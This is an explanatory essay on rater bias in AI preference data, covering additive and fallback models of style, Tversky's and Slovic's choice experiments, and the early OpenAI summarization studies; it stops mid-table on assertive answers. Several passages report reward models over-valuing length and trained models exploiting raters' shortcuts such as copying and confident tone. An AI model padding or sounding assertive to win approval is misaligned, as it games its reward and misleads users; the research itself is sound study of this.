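Some raters may have a slight but constant liking for longer answers, while others may fall back on length only when they can't choose by content. Both kinds of rater will tend to pick the longer of two equally good answers, so their choices look the same on near-ties. Their choices differ when one answer is clearly better, because only the first kind of rater still gives weight to length.

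A rater with a constant liking for style can prefer a wrong answer even after noticing the error, if the answer looks attractive enough. A rater who uses style only as a fallback can prefer a wrong answer for its style only if they missed the error or thought it too small to decide the choice.

### Two models of the rater

The additive model describes a constant style bias:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(a · quality gap + b · style gap)

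The quality gap is A's quality in substance minus B's, and the style gap is the same difference for a superficial cue such as length. The weights a, on quality, and b, on style, stay the same for every pair. Suppose that a is 1, b is 0.5, and the answers differ by one unit of style. If they are equal in quality, the rater picks A 38% of the time when B has more style and 62% when A has more. If A leads by three units of quality, giving A the style advantage instead of B raises the rate at which the rater picks A only from 92% to 97%.

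So style changes the percentages most at near-ties, even though its weight stays the same. The weight acts on the quantity inside the brackets, which statisticians call the log-odds. Reversing the style gap always raises the log-odds by 1, from −0.5 to 0.5 when quality is equal and from 2.5 to 3.5 when A is far better. But a rater who already picks A 92% of the time has little room to pick it more often. A study finding that length sways close calls more than clear ones is therefore not, by itself, evidence that raters fall back on style.

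In the fallback model, b depends on the size of the quality gap. A simple version sets b to 0.5 when the gap is below 1 and to 0 when it is larger. The table shows how often a rater would pick A under each model, first when B has one more unit of style and then when A does.

| A's lead in quality | Additive model | Fallback model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38%, then 62% | 38%, then 62% |
| 1.5 | 73%, then 88% | 82% both times |
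| 3 | 92%, then 97% | 95% both times |

The models are easiest to tell apart when the quality gap is moderate. At a gap of 1.5, an experimenter would need about 105 choices in each arrangement for an 80% chance of detecting the additive model's effect at the usual 5% significance level. At a gap of 3, the experimenter would need about 360.

Very large style gaps would also distinguish the two models. In the additive model, six extra units of style cancel a three-unit deficit in quality, so the rater picks the worse answer half the time. In the fallback model, no amount of style can cancel that deficit, because style has no weight once the quality gap passes the threshold.

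### Tversky's lexicographic semiorder

The strictest form of fallback is the lexicographic semiorder. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, illustrates it with an employer who cares far more about applicants' intelligence than their experience, but knows that IQ scores are imprecise. If two applicants' scores differ by more than 3 points, the employer picks the brighter one. Otherwise the employer treats them as equally bright and picks the more experienced one. ("Lexicographic" refers to dictionary order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. "Semiorder" refers to treating small differences as ties.)

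A rater who followed this rule would pick the better answer if the quality gap exceeded a threshold, and otherwise the answer with more style. Suppose the threshold is 1 and there are three answers:

| Answer | Quality | Style |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0.7 | 1 |
| C | 1.4 | 0 |

A and B differ by 0.7 in quality, which is below the threshold, so the rater picks A for its style. The rater picks B over C for the same reason. But A and C differ by 1.4, which is above the threshold, so the rater picks C over A for its quality. These preferences are intransitive, because the rater prefers A to B and B to C but does not prefer A to C.

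No single score per answer can reproduce these preferences, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's, which is impossible. This limits any reward model that scores answers one at a time. Single scores can represent the preferences of an additive rater with the weights used above, who values A, B and C at 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 and so tends to prefer C to B, B to A, and C to A.

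The semiorder is an extreme case because the rater ignores quality differences below the threshold. A milder fallback needn't produce a circle. Under the fallback model above, the rater picks B over A 55% of the time, C over B 55% of the time, and C over A 80% of the time. These preferences give a consistent order, C over B over A, but no set of Bradley–Terry scores fits all three percentages. Scores that match the two 55% figures predict that C beats A only 60% of the time. So raters may be falling back on style even if their choices contain no circle.

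Tversky set out to produce circular preferences in people. He showed students pairs of gambles, with the payoff printed as a number and the chance of winning drawn as a sector of a disc. The five gambles ranged from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Students could easily see that one gamble paid 25 cents more than its neighbour, but a difference of 1/24 in the size of a sector was hard to judge. Tversky expected some students to choose by payoff when comparing neighbouring gambles and by probability when comparing distant ones.

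Eight of 18 students showed signs of this in a preliminary session. Tversky had those eight choose between every pair of gambles 20 times over five weeks. Six of them had majority choices that formed a cycle, and for five the violation of transitivity was statistically significant. One student chose the higher payoff 75% to 85% of the time between adjacent gambles, but chose the $5.00 gamble over the $4.00 one only 15% of the time.

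In another experiment, Tversky asked 36 students to choose between college applicants. He told them that intellectual ability mattered most, and that emotional stability and social skill had some value too. He kept the 15 students who chose by ability only when the applicants differed widely in it, estimated each student's threshold, and built new applicants around it. The students' choices were circular in 30.7% of the sets of three applicants. Transitive preferences with some random inconsistency would have produced 19.9%, and the semiorder 30.2%. None of the students had realised that their choices were circular.

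Tversky kept only the students who had already shown the pattern, so his results show that some people choose this way under favourable conditions. They give little evidence of how many do so elsewhere. The pattern was also less common when the options were further apart. Of 36 new students, 13 showed it with the original gambles, but only 6 did when he doubled the steps in probability.

Judging AI answers is partly like choosing between Tversky's gambles. Length and layout are visible at a glance, like the printed payoffs, while correctness takes effort to judge, like the sectors of the disc. But raters usually read one answer and then the other. Tversky argues that people who see options one at a time are more likely to value each as a whole, and choosing that way can't produce circular preferences.

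### Other explanations for circular choices

Circular choices don't prove that a rater falls back on style, because a rater who gives style a constant weight can make them too. Suppose a rater squares the quality gap, so that small gaps count for very little and large ones for a great deal, and gives each unit of style a weight of 0.8. If B is 0.7 units better than A in quality and A is one unit ahead in style, quality counts for 0.49 and style for 0.8, so the rater chooses A. If the same gaps separate B and C, the rater chooses B over C. Between A and C, both gaps are twice as large, so C's lead in quality counts for 1.96 and A's lead in style for only 1.6, and the rater chooses C. These choices form a circle even though the rater weighs both quality and style in every comparison.

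Tversky considers people who convert the gap on each dimension into an advantage and then add up the advantages. He proves that with two dimensions, such as quality and style, their choices are always transitive only if the two conversions have the same shape apart from the unit of measurement. With three or more dimensions, every conversion must be proportional to the gap. The example violates transitivity because it squares the quality gap but not the style gap.

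A mixture of tastes can also produce a circle. Suppose three raters rank the answers A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B. Each rater is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Preference datasets pool the choices of many raters, so a circle in the pooled data may not reflect how any individual chooses.

One person whose taste changes from week to week could produce the same result. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reconsider Tversky's data and argue that there is no unambiguous evidence that individuals have intransitive preferences. In *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) trace the controversy to Tversky's statistical analysis, which did not allow each participant to have a different true order of preference.

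The student with the 15% figure illustrates the difficulty. The five links in that student's circle had shares of 75%, 85%, 80%, 85% and 85%, which add up to 4.1. A consistent ranking can satisfy at most four of the five links, so someone who switched between consistent rankings could total at most 4. With 20 choices per pair, chance could easily produce the extra 0.1.

### How people choose between equally good options

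*Consistency of Choice Between Equally-Valued Alternatives* (Slovic, 1974) tested whether people choose at random between two options that they have set equal themselves. In one experiment, 101 students compared ten pairs of options, such as gift packages that combined cash and a coupon book. Each pair was missing one number, and the students filled in the value that would make both options equally good. Later in the session, they had to choose between the two options in each pair.

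Of the participants, 78% took the option that was better on the dimension they considered more important, compared with about half if they had chosen at random. The share ranged from 64% when the options were athletes to 88% when they were gift packages. A week later, 80% of the choices were the same.

People may have given the important dimension too little weight when they filled in the missing number, so that the options weren't equal. Slovic addressed this by telling 11 office workers that two typists were equally good overall, but that one was faster and the other produced neater and more attractive pages. Ten chose the typist with the better-looking work. One worker explained that other people would see the quality of the page but wouldn't know how long it took to type.

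These experiments are evidence that people break ties consistently, but not that they prefer style. A rater who followed Slovic's pattern would pick a correct, plain answer over a slightly less accurate, better formatted one, if correctness mattered more to them. The typist comparisons don't show a preference for style either, because producing an attractive page is part of a typist's job. Slovic's pairs were also trade-offs in which people could see a difference on each dimension. In a near-tie between AI answers, the rater sees no difference in substance, so the more important dimension can't decide the choice.

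Slovic explains the choices by how easy they are to justify. This part of his account may apply better to AI answers, since a rater can easily defend a long answer as more thorough. But he leaves open whether people always care about having a good justification, or whether it is "called into play only when no other criteria lead to decision". His experiments can't distinguish a constant liking from a fallback, because people had supposedly judged the options in every pair to be equal.

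Slovic's finding became known as the prominence effect. *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 2012, reprinted from 1988) develops the idea that an attribute's weight depends on the task. People give the more important attribute more weight when they choose between options than when they adjust one option to match another. Raters may therefore weigh correctness and style differently when they pick a winner than when they score each answer separately.

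In the legal study by Yang and colleagues, lawyers who chose directly between two documents preferred the one written to a higher standard 66.9% of the time. When lawyers from the same pool instead scored documents against a checklist, the higher-standard document won only 54.2% of comparisons. The lawyers choosing directly may have noticed qualities that the checklist missed, or they may have given more weight to length, since the higher-standard document was nearly always longer.

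People can settle a tie consistently without knowing how they did it. In 1977, Nisbett and Wilson reported an experiment in which 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it had any effect when interviewers asked about it directly. Nisbett and Wilson concede that some people may have denied it to avoid looking foolish.

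The stockings were identical, so they are a better example of a tie than Slovic's options. The result shows that a feature unrelated to quality can decide a tie in a consistent direction, and that asking raters for their reasons may not reveal it. It doesn't show that people ignore position when the options differ, and Nisbett and Wilson also found a position effect among four different nightgowns. They describe the effect for stockings as quite large, but an additive model also predicts a larger effect among identical options.

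The position people prefer also varies. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* lists studies in which people preferred the middle item, including studies of highlighter pens, chairs and chewing gum. Developers can show answers in random order so that position favours each answer equally often. This doesn't work for length, because a long answer is long wherever it appears.

Raters might rely on style to save effort. Survey researchers call it satisficing when respondents give a merely acceptable answer because the best one would take a lot of thought. They may, for example, pick the first reasonable option or agree with whatever statement they read. *Satisficing*, a survey report on this behaviour among people to whom the topic matters little personally, argues that answer quality depends partly on respondents' ability and motivation and on the demands of the survey.

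Raters resemble these respondents when they judge answers to questions they never asked. Someone comparing two long explanations of a tax rule may look for an obvious mistake, find none, and pick the one that seems more complete. This would be a fallback, with a threshold that rises when the rater is tired or the subject is hard. But a rater who skims every pair and goes by appearance would also save effort, and their choices would be closer to what an additive model with a small a predicts. Surveys show that people often save effort, but they don't show which of these shortcuts raters take.

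### A test that separates the models

To tell a constant liking for style from a fallback on style, researchers need to vary quality and style independently and check whether the weight of style depends on the difference in quality between the answers. Statisticians call this an interaction.

Researchers could plant errors in correct answers, as RM-Bench does, so that some pairs differ by no errors, some by a minor one and some by a serious one. They would write each answer in a plain and a more elaborate style that make the same claims. In half the comparisons the better answer would have the elaborate style, and in the other half the worse one would. When both answers were equally correct, each would have it half the time. The researchers could then fit

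log-odds of choosing A = a · quality gap + b · style gap + c · |quality gap| · style gap

where the vertical bars mean the size of the gap regardless of which answer is better. If c is zero, the style weight is constant. If c is negative, style counts for less as the quality gap grows, as the fallback model predicts. The test has to use log-odds, because in percentages the additive model also shows style mattering less when one answer is clearly better.

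Researchers have to measure quality independently of the rater. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment in which students watched an interview with a teacher who acted either warmly or coldly. Most who saw the warm version found his accent attractive, while most who saw the cold version found it irritating. Similarly, a rater who likes an answer's layout may judge its content more favourably. If researchers used that judgement to measure the quality gap, they would count part of the effect of style as quality.

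Random guessing can make a constant liking for style look like a fallback. Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters pick at random 10% of the time. If additive raters with the weights above do so, reversing the style gap raises the log-odds by 0.90 when quality is equal but by only 0.48 when one answer is three units better. The style weight seems to fall by almost half, although it is constant. Researchers can estimate the rate of guessing from pairs with an obvious winner and allow for it.

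Pooling raters of different ability causes a similar error. Suppose half the raters have these weights and the other half can't judge quality at all, so their a is zero. In the pooled choices, reversing the style gap raises the log-odds by 1 when quality is equal and by 0.74 when the quality gap is 3. Tversky avoided this error by treating each participant as a separate experiment, but that requires many choices from each rater.

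Differences in ability also complicate the evidence from AI judges. In the study by Hu and colleagues, Llama 3 8B was lenient towards repeated answers, but the larger Llama 3 70B wasn't and behaved like GPT-4. The smaller model may rely on length because it can't tell the answers apart, or it may give length the same weight as the larger models do but respond less to quality.

No published study appears to have run the full test on human choices between AI answers, although several contain parts of it. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual evaluation of language models, found that people slightly favoured the longer answer. This preference grew with the difference in length up to 100 words, then weakened. *PARIKSHA* suggests that very long answers in its data may contain gibberish, in which case quality changed along with length. It doesn't compare the effect of length at different quality gaps.

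*Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) comes closer to measuring a threshold. It had 94 people rate answers presented as text or audio and either pick a winner or declare a tie. When people picked a winner, their ratings of the two answers differed by an average of 41.7 points for text and 27.9 for audio. Readers may have needed a larger difference before picking a winner, or they may have used a wider range of ratings. Longer answers received higher ratings, especially as text. Because the quality gap is based on the raters' own scores, part of it may reflect length.

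*The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) tested AI judges rather than people. Each judge saw the same factual answer with and without a bullet point and had to say which version was more faithful. In a separate task, it chose between a factual answer and a made-up one. The first task measures the effect of style when quality is equal, and the second measures the effect of quality when no style difference is deliberately added. Testing how style and quality interact would also require pairs in which the bullet point is sometimes on the factual answer and sometimes on the made-up one.

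Yang and colleagues' experiment with reversed lengths comes closest to the full test. The weaker documents came from two quality levels, so the experiment can compare a smaller quality gap with a larger one. But the lengthened versions may also have gained substance. Padding the weaker documents by restating their own points would change their substance less. If lawyers still preferred the padded documents, added analysis could not be the reason.

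## Copying and length in the first RLHF experiments, 2019 to 2021

Between 2019 and 2021, OpenAI published three studies that trained language models on human choices between summaries. In 2019, raters rewarded summaries that copied sentences from the source. In 2020, raters were trained more closely and tended to favour longer summaries, and in 2021 the researchers told raters to allow for length. None of the studies varied quality and style independently, so their results can't fully show whether raters always preferred a certain style or relied on it only when the summaries seemed about equally good. But they do show which shortcuts raters took, and the 2020 study also has data on pairs of similar summaries.

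### Four-way choices between short texts

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on four tasks. In two, the model continued excerpts from books, and raters chose the happiest continuation for one task and the most vividly descriptive for the other. In the remaining two, it summarized Reddit posts and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The Reddit dataset is called TL;DR, short for "too long; didn't read", which posters write above their own summaries.

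Raters saw four outputs at a time and picked the best, so they had to read the source only once for four options. The reward model's loss extends the Bradley–Terry rule to four options:

P(output i chosen) = e^(r(i)) / [e^(r(1)) + e^(r(2)) + e^(r(3)) + e^(r(4))]

If all four scores are equal, each output has a 25% chance of being chosen. If one output scores one point higher than the other three, which are tied, its chance is 48%.

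The continuation tasks needed few labels. After the model was trained on 5,000 choices, raters preferred its continuations to those of the original model 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. Training on 20,000 choices gave almost the same result. For summaries, the researchers collected up to 60,000 labels.

Length could play only a small part in these choices. Before showing a continuation to raters, the researchers cut it at a full stop between the 16th and 24th token (a token is a word or part of a word). They cut summaries at a line break between the 55th and 75th token, and threw away samples that had no break there. The longest summary in a set of four could therefore be at most about 36% longer than the shortest. They did this so that the texts would end naturally, but it also removed most of the variation in length. That probably mattered for the descriptive task,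 because raters were asked to consider how much physical detail a text contained, and a longer text has room for more.

Ziegler and colleagues measured how often two people picked the same output out of four, which would happen 25% of the time by chance. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time. According to the main text, they agreed with the raters only 38% of the time on happy continuations and 46% on Reddit summaries. In the appendix, however, those two figures are for agreement between raters, and agreement between a researcher and a rater is 44% on continuations and 38% on summaries.

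The paper attributes part of the disagreement to pairs of similar outputs, which have no clear right answer. These pairs "play a large role" in training because the reward model learns from samples drawn from a single model. But similarity can't explain why the raters agreed less than the researchers did, since both groups judged the same kind of output. The raters may have been hurrying, or they may have understood the task differently.

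Raters also found it hard to choose between summaries with different faults, for instance when one left out the main point and another got a detail wrong. Ziegler and colleagues suggest asking raters to describe a problem with a summary instead, because two people who disagree about which fault is worse may still agree that both are real.

### Copied sentences

The summarization models that learned from 60,000 labels copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news, although nothing in their design favoured copying. For news, 78% of the summaries began with the article's first three words, but only 1.4% did so when the article opened with a label such as "Winner:". The original model avoided those openings too, so this difference doesn't show that the reward model had learned to do more than reward copied text.

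Raters preferred the copied summaries to human-written reference summaries for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. Simply using the first three sentences of the source, which requires no training, beat the reference summaries for 97% of Reddit posts and 89% of news articles, and narrowly beat the trained model too.

The researchers also checked summaries of 30 sources from each dataset and counted those whose every statement had support in the source.

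| Model | Accurate summaries of Reddit posts | Accurate summaries of news |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Trained on raters' choices | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Trained on reference summaries | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Trained on reference summaries, then on raters' choices | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

The model that copied most was also by far the most accurate. The models trained on reference summaries paraphrased more and often swapped names or merged sentences that didn't belong together.

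Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. Raters had instructions to mark down information that wasn't in the source, but none about copying. The original model sometimes copied, its copied summaries were accurate, and raters chose them, so training made copying more frequent. On this account, the raters were judging substance, and copying was a crude way to satisfy them.

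The other explanation is that raters were looking for copying itself. They could work faster that way, because seeing that a sentence appears in the source is quicker than checking whether a paraphrase is faithful. The researchers propose this because accuracy alone doesn't seem to explain why raters preferred copied text to summaries written by people. They admit they didn't notice the habit. New labels went into training almost as soon as they arrived, so a careless rater's choices could reach the reward model before anyone checked them.

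The wins over the reference summaries are weaker evidence for this habit than they appear. The researchers didn't report how accurate the reference summaries were, so raters may have had good reason to reject some of them. The paper also describes a minimum length for the models' summaries but not for the references. In one printed example, about a stranded solar plane, the reference is two short sentences and the trained model's summary is about twice as long. So length may have contributed to these wins, even though it varied little between the outputs used to train the reward model.

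Neither explanation requires the summaries to be nearly equal in quality. Early in training, a copied summary would often have been clearly better than the others. If each of the original model's summaries had a 20% chance of being accurate, independently of the others, a set of four would contain exactly one accurate summary 41% of the time and two or more only 18% of the time. A rater who picked the only accurate summary because it was copied would have used a shortcut, even though one summary was clearly better. By the end of training, nearly every news summary consisted of copied sentences, so raters could no longer use copying to choose between them.

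The researchers could have paired a copied summary with an accurate paraphrase of the same facts to test whether raters also relied on copying as a cue when quality was equal.

### Closer training of raters

The second study tried to fix the mismatch between what raters chose and what the researchers wanted. Stiennon and colleagues collected labels in large batches instead of feeding them into training as they arrived, which left time for checks. New raters went through paid training on a shared set of summaries, and sometimes they were shown immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Before reading the post and comparing two summaries, raters wrote down what each summary seemed to mean. This exposed ambiguities they might have missed after reading the post. The researchers answered questions in a shared chat room, held video calls about disagreements, and dismissed the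 raters who performed worst.

Raters then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. These were choices between two summaries, where chance gives 50%, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2019. A rough way to compare them is to rescale agreement so that chance counts as 0 and perfect agreement as 1:

rescaled agreement = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

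On this scale, agreement between raters and researchers was between 0.17 and 0.28 in 2019 and rose to 0.54 in 2020. Agreement among the researchers barely changed, from 0.47 to 0.46. The comparisons had therefore not become much easier for the researchers, which suggests that the training and supervision of raters caused the increase.

The 77% figure excludes comparisons where either person had expressed indifference, so little can be inferred from it about declared ties. It also covers only pairs of summaries by one small model. The researchers put agreement across the whole training set at about 73%, or 0.46 on the same scale.

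Researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons when they judged separately, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. Politeness may explain some of the increase, but the increase also suggests that many close calls had an answer both people could accept once someone pointed out a missed detail.

Closer supervision seems to have weakened raters' preference for copied text in summaries of Reddit posts. In 2019, raters had overwhelmingly preferred a post's opening sentences to the poster's own summary. Stiennon and colleagues found that such openings did poorly with their raters. One post complains about a boyfriend who neglects his studies for a video game, but its opening says only that the couple have dated for a year and that it has been great. As a summary, the opening scored 7 out of 7 for accuracy but 1 for coverage and 2 overall, and someone who checked only for copying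 would have missed the poor coverage.

This reversal is the best evidence that the 2019 raters were taking a shortcut. It isn't conclusive, because the 2020 study filtered out very short reference summaries, which tended to be worse, and used openings of two sentences instead of three.

On news, the trained raters still preferred the first three sentences of an article to the reference summary. From 143 of these comparisons, the researchers studied the 20 in which the opening had won by at least three points on a seven-point scale. In 13 of them the reference summary left out a key point, probably because its author assumed that readers had already seen the headline. In 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article. Raters who couldn't see the headline had good reason to mark these summaries down. So the 2019 raters' preference for copied news summaries may have been partly reasonable,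 but their preference for the openings of Reddit posts is harder to defend.

Training on raters' choices did not lead the 2020 models to rely on copying. By a measure based on shared word pairs, the larger model's Reddit summaries overlapped with the source by 49% before this training and 46% after. But the training began from a model that had already learned to imitate human-written summaries. In 2019, models that started the same way copied whole sentences only 6% of the time for Reddit posts and 30% for news. The starting point may therefore explain the lack of copying just as well as the way the raters were trained.

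### Taking length out of a preference rate

Length could influence preferences more in the second study. Stiennon and colleagues allowed summaries of up to 48 tokens and kept only reference summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, so one summary could be twice as long as another. Their instructions listed six qualities roughly in order of importance, with conciseness fifth, after accuracy and clarity. The models learned to write summaries close to the 48-token limit.

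The researchers therefore asked how often raters would prefer the model's summaries to the references if both were equally long. They fitted a logistic regression to their human comparisons:

log-odds of choosing A = q(A's source) − q(B's source) + c · log(length of A / length of B)

Each source, either a model or the people who wrote the reference summaries, has a single number q for how attractive its summaries are apart from their length, and c is the weight of length. The regression finds the values of q and c that best predict the raters' choices. To compare two sources without the effect of length, the researchers set the log ratio of the lengths to zero, as if the summaries were equally long, and converted the remaining difference in q back into a percentage.

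Controlling for length lowered the rate at which raters preferred the larger model's summaries to the references by about 5 points, to about 65%. Length also explained about a third of the gap between this model and one of the same size that had learned only from reference summaries. To illustrate the 5-point drop with invented numbers, suppose the model's q exceeds the references' by 0.62, and its extra length adds 0.23 at typical lengths. The total is then 0.85, and raters choose the model's summary 70% of the time. Without the 0.23, they would choose it 65% of the time.

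Most of the advantage over the references therefore remains, but the regression can't show why raters liked length. Because q is an average over all of a source's summaries, it doesn't capture differences between two summaries from the same source. If the longer one also mentions an important event that the shorter one omits, the regression attributes the rater's choice to length. This probably happened often, because the trained model had improved most in coverage. Some of the 5 points may therefore reflect the added content rather than length itself.

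The regression also can't show whether raters fell back on length only when two answers were close, because it gives length the same weight c in every comparison, as the additive model of a rater does. If they did, c would be an average of a large weight in the close comparisons and zero in the others.

Controlling for length had a larger effect on news, where lengths varied more. The first three sentences of an article averaged 475 characters and scored 6.23 out of 7, while the reference summaries averaged 314 characters and scored 5.54. The researchers used the relation between length and rating to estimate that the opening sentences would have scored 5.68 at 314 characters, which removes about four fifths of their lead.

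### Edits that shorten a summary

In another test from the 2020 study, Stiennon and colleagues asked raters to improve summaries with small edits, then had other raters choose between the original and the edited version. The larger reward model scored the same pairs. When the edits made a summary shorter, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. (The appendix has slightly different figures, 76.2% and 66.0%.) When the edits made a summary longer, people preferred the edited version 88.6% of the time, and the reward model scored it higher 89.2% of the time.

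The reward model preferred the edited summary about as often as people did when the edit added text, but much less often than they did when it removed text. People also preferred shortening edits less often than lengthening ones, but that may be because the shortening edits were less successful or removed something useful. The gap between people and the reward model is stronger evidence, because both judged the same edits, and it suggests that the reward model gave length more weight than people did.

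A cruder test gave a similar result. The researchers compared a post's title with the same title written twice, which adds length but no information. The larger reward model preferred the single title in only 58% of cases, compared with 85% for the smaller one, so greater size didn't solve the problem here.

These results are more about a reward model's errors than raters' habits. Every edit was meant as an improvement, so people could probably tell which version was better in most pairs. A reward model that prefers the longer, worse version of such a pair has learned to favor length even when people can see a difference in quality.

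### A length budget for each summary

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, tried to deal with length before raters made their choices. They trained versions of GPT-3 to summarize whole novels in stages. The model summarized short passages, then groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary covered the book. At each stage, raters compared summaries only with the text the model had been given, so they didn't need to have read the novel.

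The researchers worried that if raters preferred longer summaries, the models would learn to write the longest ones allowed, so they told raters to judge each summary by how well it used its own length. If one summary had 100 tokens and the other 200, raters were to imagine that these were the two writers' length limits and decide which writer had used the available space better.

Suppose a short summary covers the four main events of a chapter, and a long one covers the same four but also describes the furniture. A rater who asks which is more informative may choose the long one. The short one should win under the budget rule, because the other used half its tokens on trivia. But if the long summary instead adds two minor events that help explain the plot, the rater can't rely on a quick impression of completeness and has to imagine what a good 200-token summary would have contained.

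It also changes what the training rewards. A longer summary might contain more of what a reader wants and still lose because it is less efficient. This works better for book summaries, where the developer sets the length, than for a chatbot's answers, where deciding how much to say is part of the task.

Wu and colleagues report that length had an "insignificant effect on summary quality" in their data, so they didn't need to correct for it. They give no figures for this and no comparison with raters who worked without the budget rule. Other parts of the study also discouraged long summaries. The guidelines penalised small, unimportant details, many of the raters had already worked on the 2020 study, and a second rater often reviewed the first one's work. The researchers also set hard limits of 128 to 384 tokens, depending on the stage, although the models seldom reached them. The result is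 encouraging, but it doesn't show how much the budget rule contributed.

The model could still pick up other surface patterns. At one point during reinforcement learning, it tended strongly to begin summaries by saying that some character "reflects". The researchers attribute this to a loss of variety during training and don't say that raters liked the phrase.

The study could also have tested whether people fall back on length when they can't judge content. Raters agreed less often when the summaries they worked from were incoherent, since a summary of a confusing text is hard to judge. If raters fell back on length, then length should have mattered more for these texts than for clear ones. The researchers had the coherence ratings needed to check this, but they report only the overall effect of length.

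### Choices between two samples from one model

The most relevant evidence on near-ties is in an appendix to the 2020 study. To exclude differences between models, Stiennon and colleagues looked only at pairs of summaries written by the same model at the same setting. They counted how often raters chose the longer summary and how often they chose the one that copied more. The "supervised" models in the table had learned only from reference summaries.

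| Model that wrote both summaries | Agreement between raters | Longer one chosen | More copied one chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller supervised model, Reddit | 68.6% | 54.4% | 58.0% |
| Larger supervised model, Reddit | 70.8% | 56.9% | 56.4% |
| Larger model trained on raters' choices, Reddit | 60.4% | 55.8% | 52.7% |
| Larger supervised model, news | 66.9% | 62.4% | 49.6% |

Raters slightly preferred longer samples in every row. People often agreed about which of two samples from the same model was better, so such pairs aren't necessarily near-ties. Pairs from the model trained on raters' choices are probably the closest to ties, since agreement was lowest there.

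If raters relied more on length when quality was close, they should have chosen the longer summary more often in those pairs than in the other Reddit pairs. They chose it 55.8% of the time, about the same as before, which is mild evidence that they didn't rely on length much more. But the standard error is 2.2 points, which could hide a modest increase. The trained model also tended to write near the length limit, so its two summaries may have been too similar in length for length to affect the choice much.

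However, when at least three raters had judged a pair from the trained model, the majority chose the longer summary 80% of the time, compared with 61% and 55% for the two supervised models on Reddit. Majorities can reveal a shared preference that is hard to see in single choices, but if each rater independently had a 55.8% chance of picking the longer summary, a majority of three would pick it only about 59% of the time. The 80% figure has a standard error of 8.9 points, which implies a sample of about 20 pairs, so it may well be due to chance.

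The copying figures fit the view that copying was a sign of accuracy. On pairs from the smaller supervised model, the researchers chose the summary with more copied text 62% of the time, slightly more often than the raters did. The researchers knew about the shortcut and had no reason to rush, so they probably chose those summaries because they contained fewer mistakes. The model trained on the raters' choices received better ratings for accuracy, and copying predicted raters' choices between its summaries less well. If raters had been falling back on copying as a shortcut, it should have predicted their choices better for this model.

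The three studies therefore give good evidence that raters used shortcuts and slightly preferred longer answers, but almost no evidence that either tendency was stronger when two answers were nearly equal. The raters' nine-point confidence ratings could help test this on the 2020 data. If length predicted choices better when raters were unsure, after controlling for the difference in length, that would suggest they relied on length when they couldn't otherwise decide. This evidence would be imperfect, because length may also affect how confident a rater feels.

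## Confident tone and the judgement of truth

A rater can like an answer's length or layout and still see that the answer is wrong, but confidence is harder to set aside because people normally take it as a sign that a statement is true. Suppose someone asks when a museum closes, and one answer is "It closes at six" while the other is "I think it closes at five, but please check." The person will probably believe the first answer and pick it. If the museum closes at five, they will have picked the wrong answer while thinking they chose it for its substance.

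The additive model of a rater can include this effect with one more weight:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(a · (quality gap + d · tone gap) + b · tone gap)

As before, a is the weight on quality and b is the rater's liking for the cue itself. The new weight, d, is how much one unit of confident tone shifts the rater's estimate of quality. For example, a rater with a = 1 and b = 0, who doesn't care about tone for its own sake, compares two answers. Answer A is correct but cautious, and is better by one unit of quality. Answer B contains an error but sounds one unit more confident. The rater picks A 73% of the time if d is 0, 50% if d is 1, because the answers look tied, and 27% if d is 2, because B looks better.

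A rater who knowingly breaks a tie could instead press a tie button or follow a rule such as preferring the shorter answer. Neither helps a rater who has mistaken the confident answer for the better one, because that rater doesn't see a tie. Using style only in close calls doesn't help either, because the rater judges closeness by the perceived gap, which tone has already affected. Choices alone can't separate the two effects, because they only let researchers estimate the total weight on tone, a · d + b. Researchers therefore also need to ask raters which answers contain errors.

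### Errors in cautious and assertive answers

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) varied the style of outputs from five 2023 models: Llama 2 13B Chat, Falcon 40B, MPT 30B, and two sizes of Cohere's Command. The models summarized news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. In four of the five conditions, the researchers inserted a short instruction, or preamble, before each request, which raters never saw. One preamble told the model to be cautious, defensive and uncertain, as if it didn't know the topic. Another told it to be authoritative, assertive and persuasive, as if it knew the topic very well. The other two asked for simple words, as if to a child, or technical language, as if from an expert. The fifth condition had no preamble. Together, the five conditions produced 1,500 outputs.

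Three separate groups of native English speakers, recruited through Prolific, rated the outputs. The first scored overall quality from 1 to 5, the second marked whether each output contained various types of error, and the third rated assertiveness and complexity. The researchers told the second group to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They also checked 300 outputs themselves for each type of error and used their verdicts to estimate the true error rates.

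The table shows the share of outputs with a factual error and the share with an inconsistency, which means misrepresenting information in the request. It leaves out refusals, which the cautious preamble raised from 3.5% to 24%.

| Preamble | Factual errors: raters | Factual errors: researchers | Inconsistencies: raters | Inconsistencies: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
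| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

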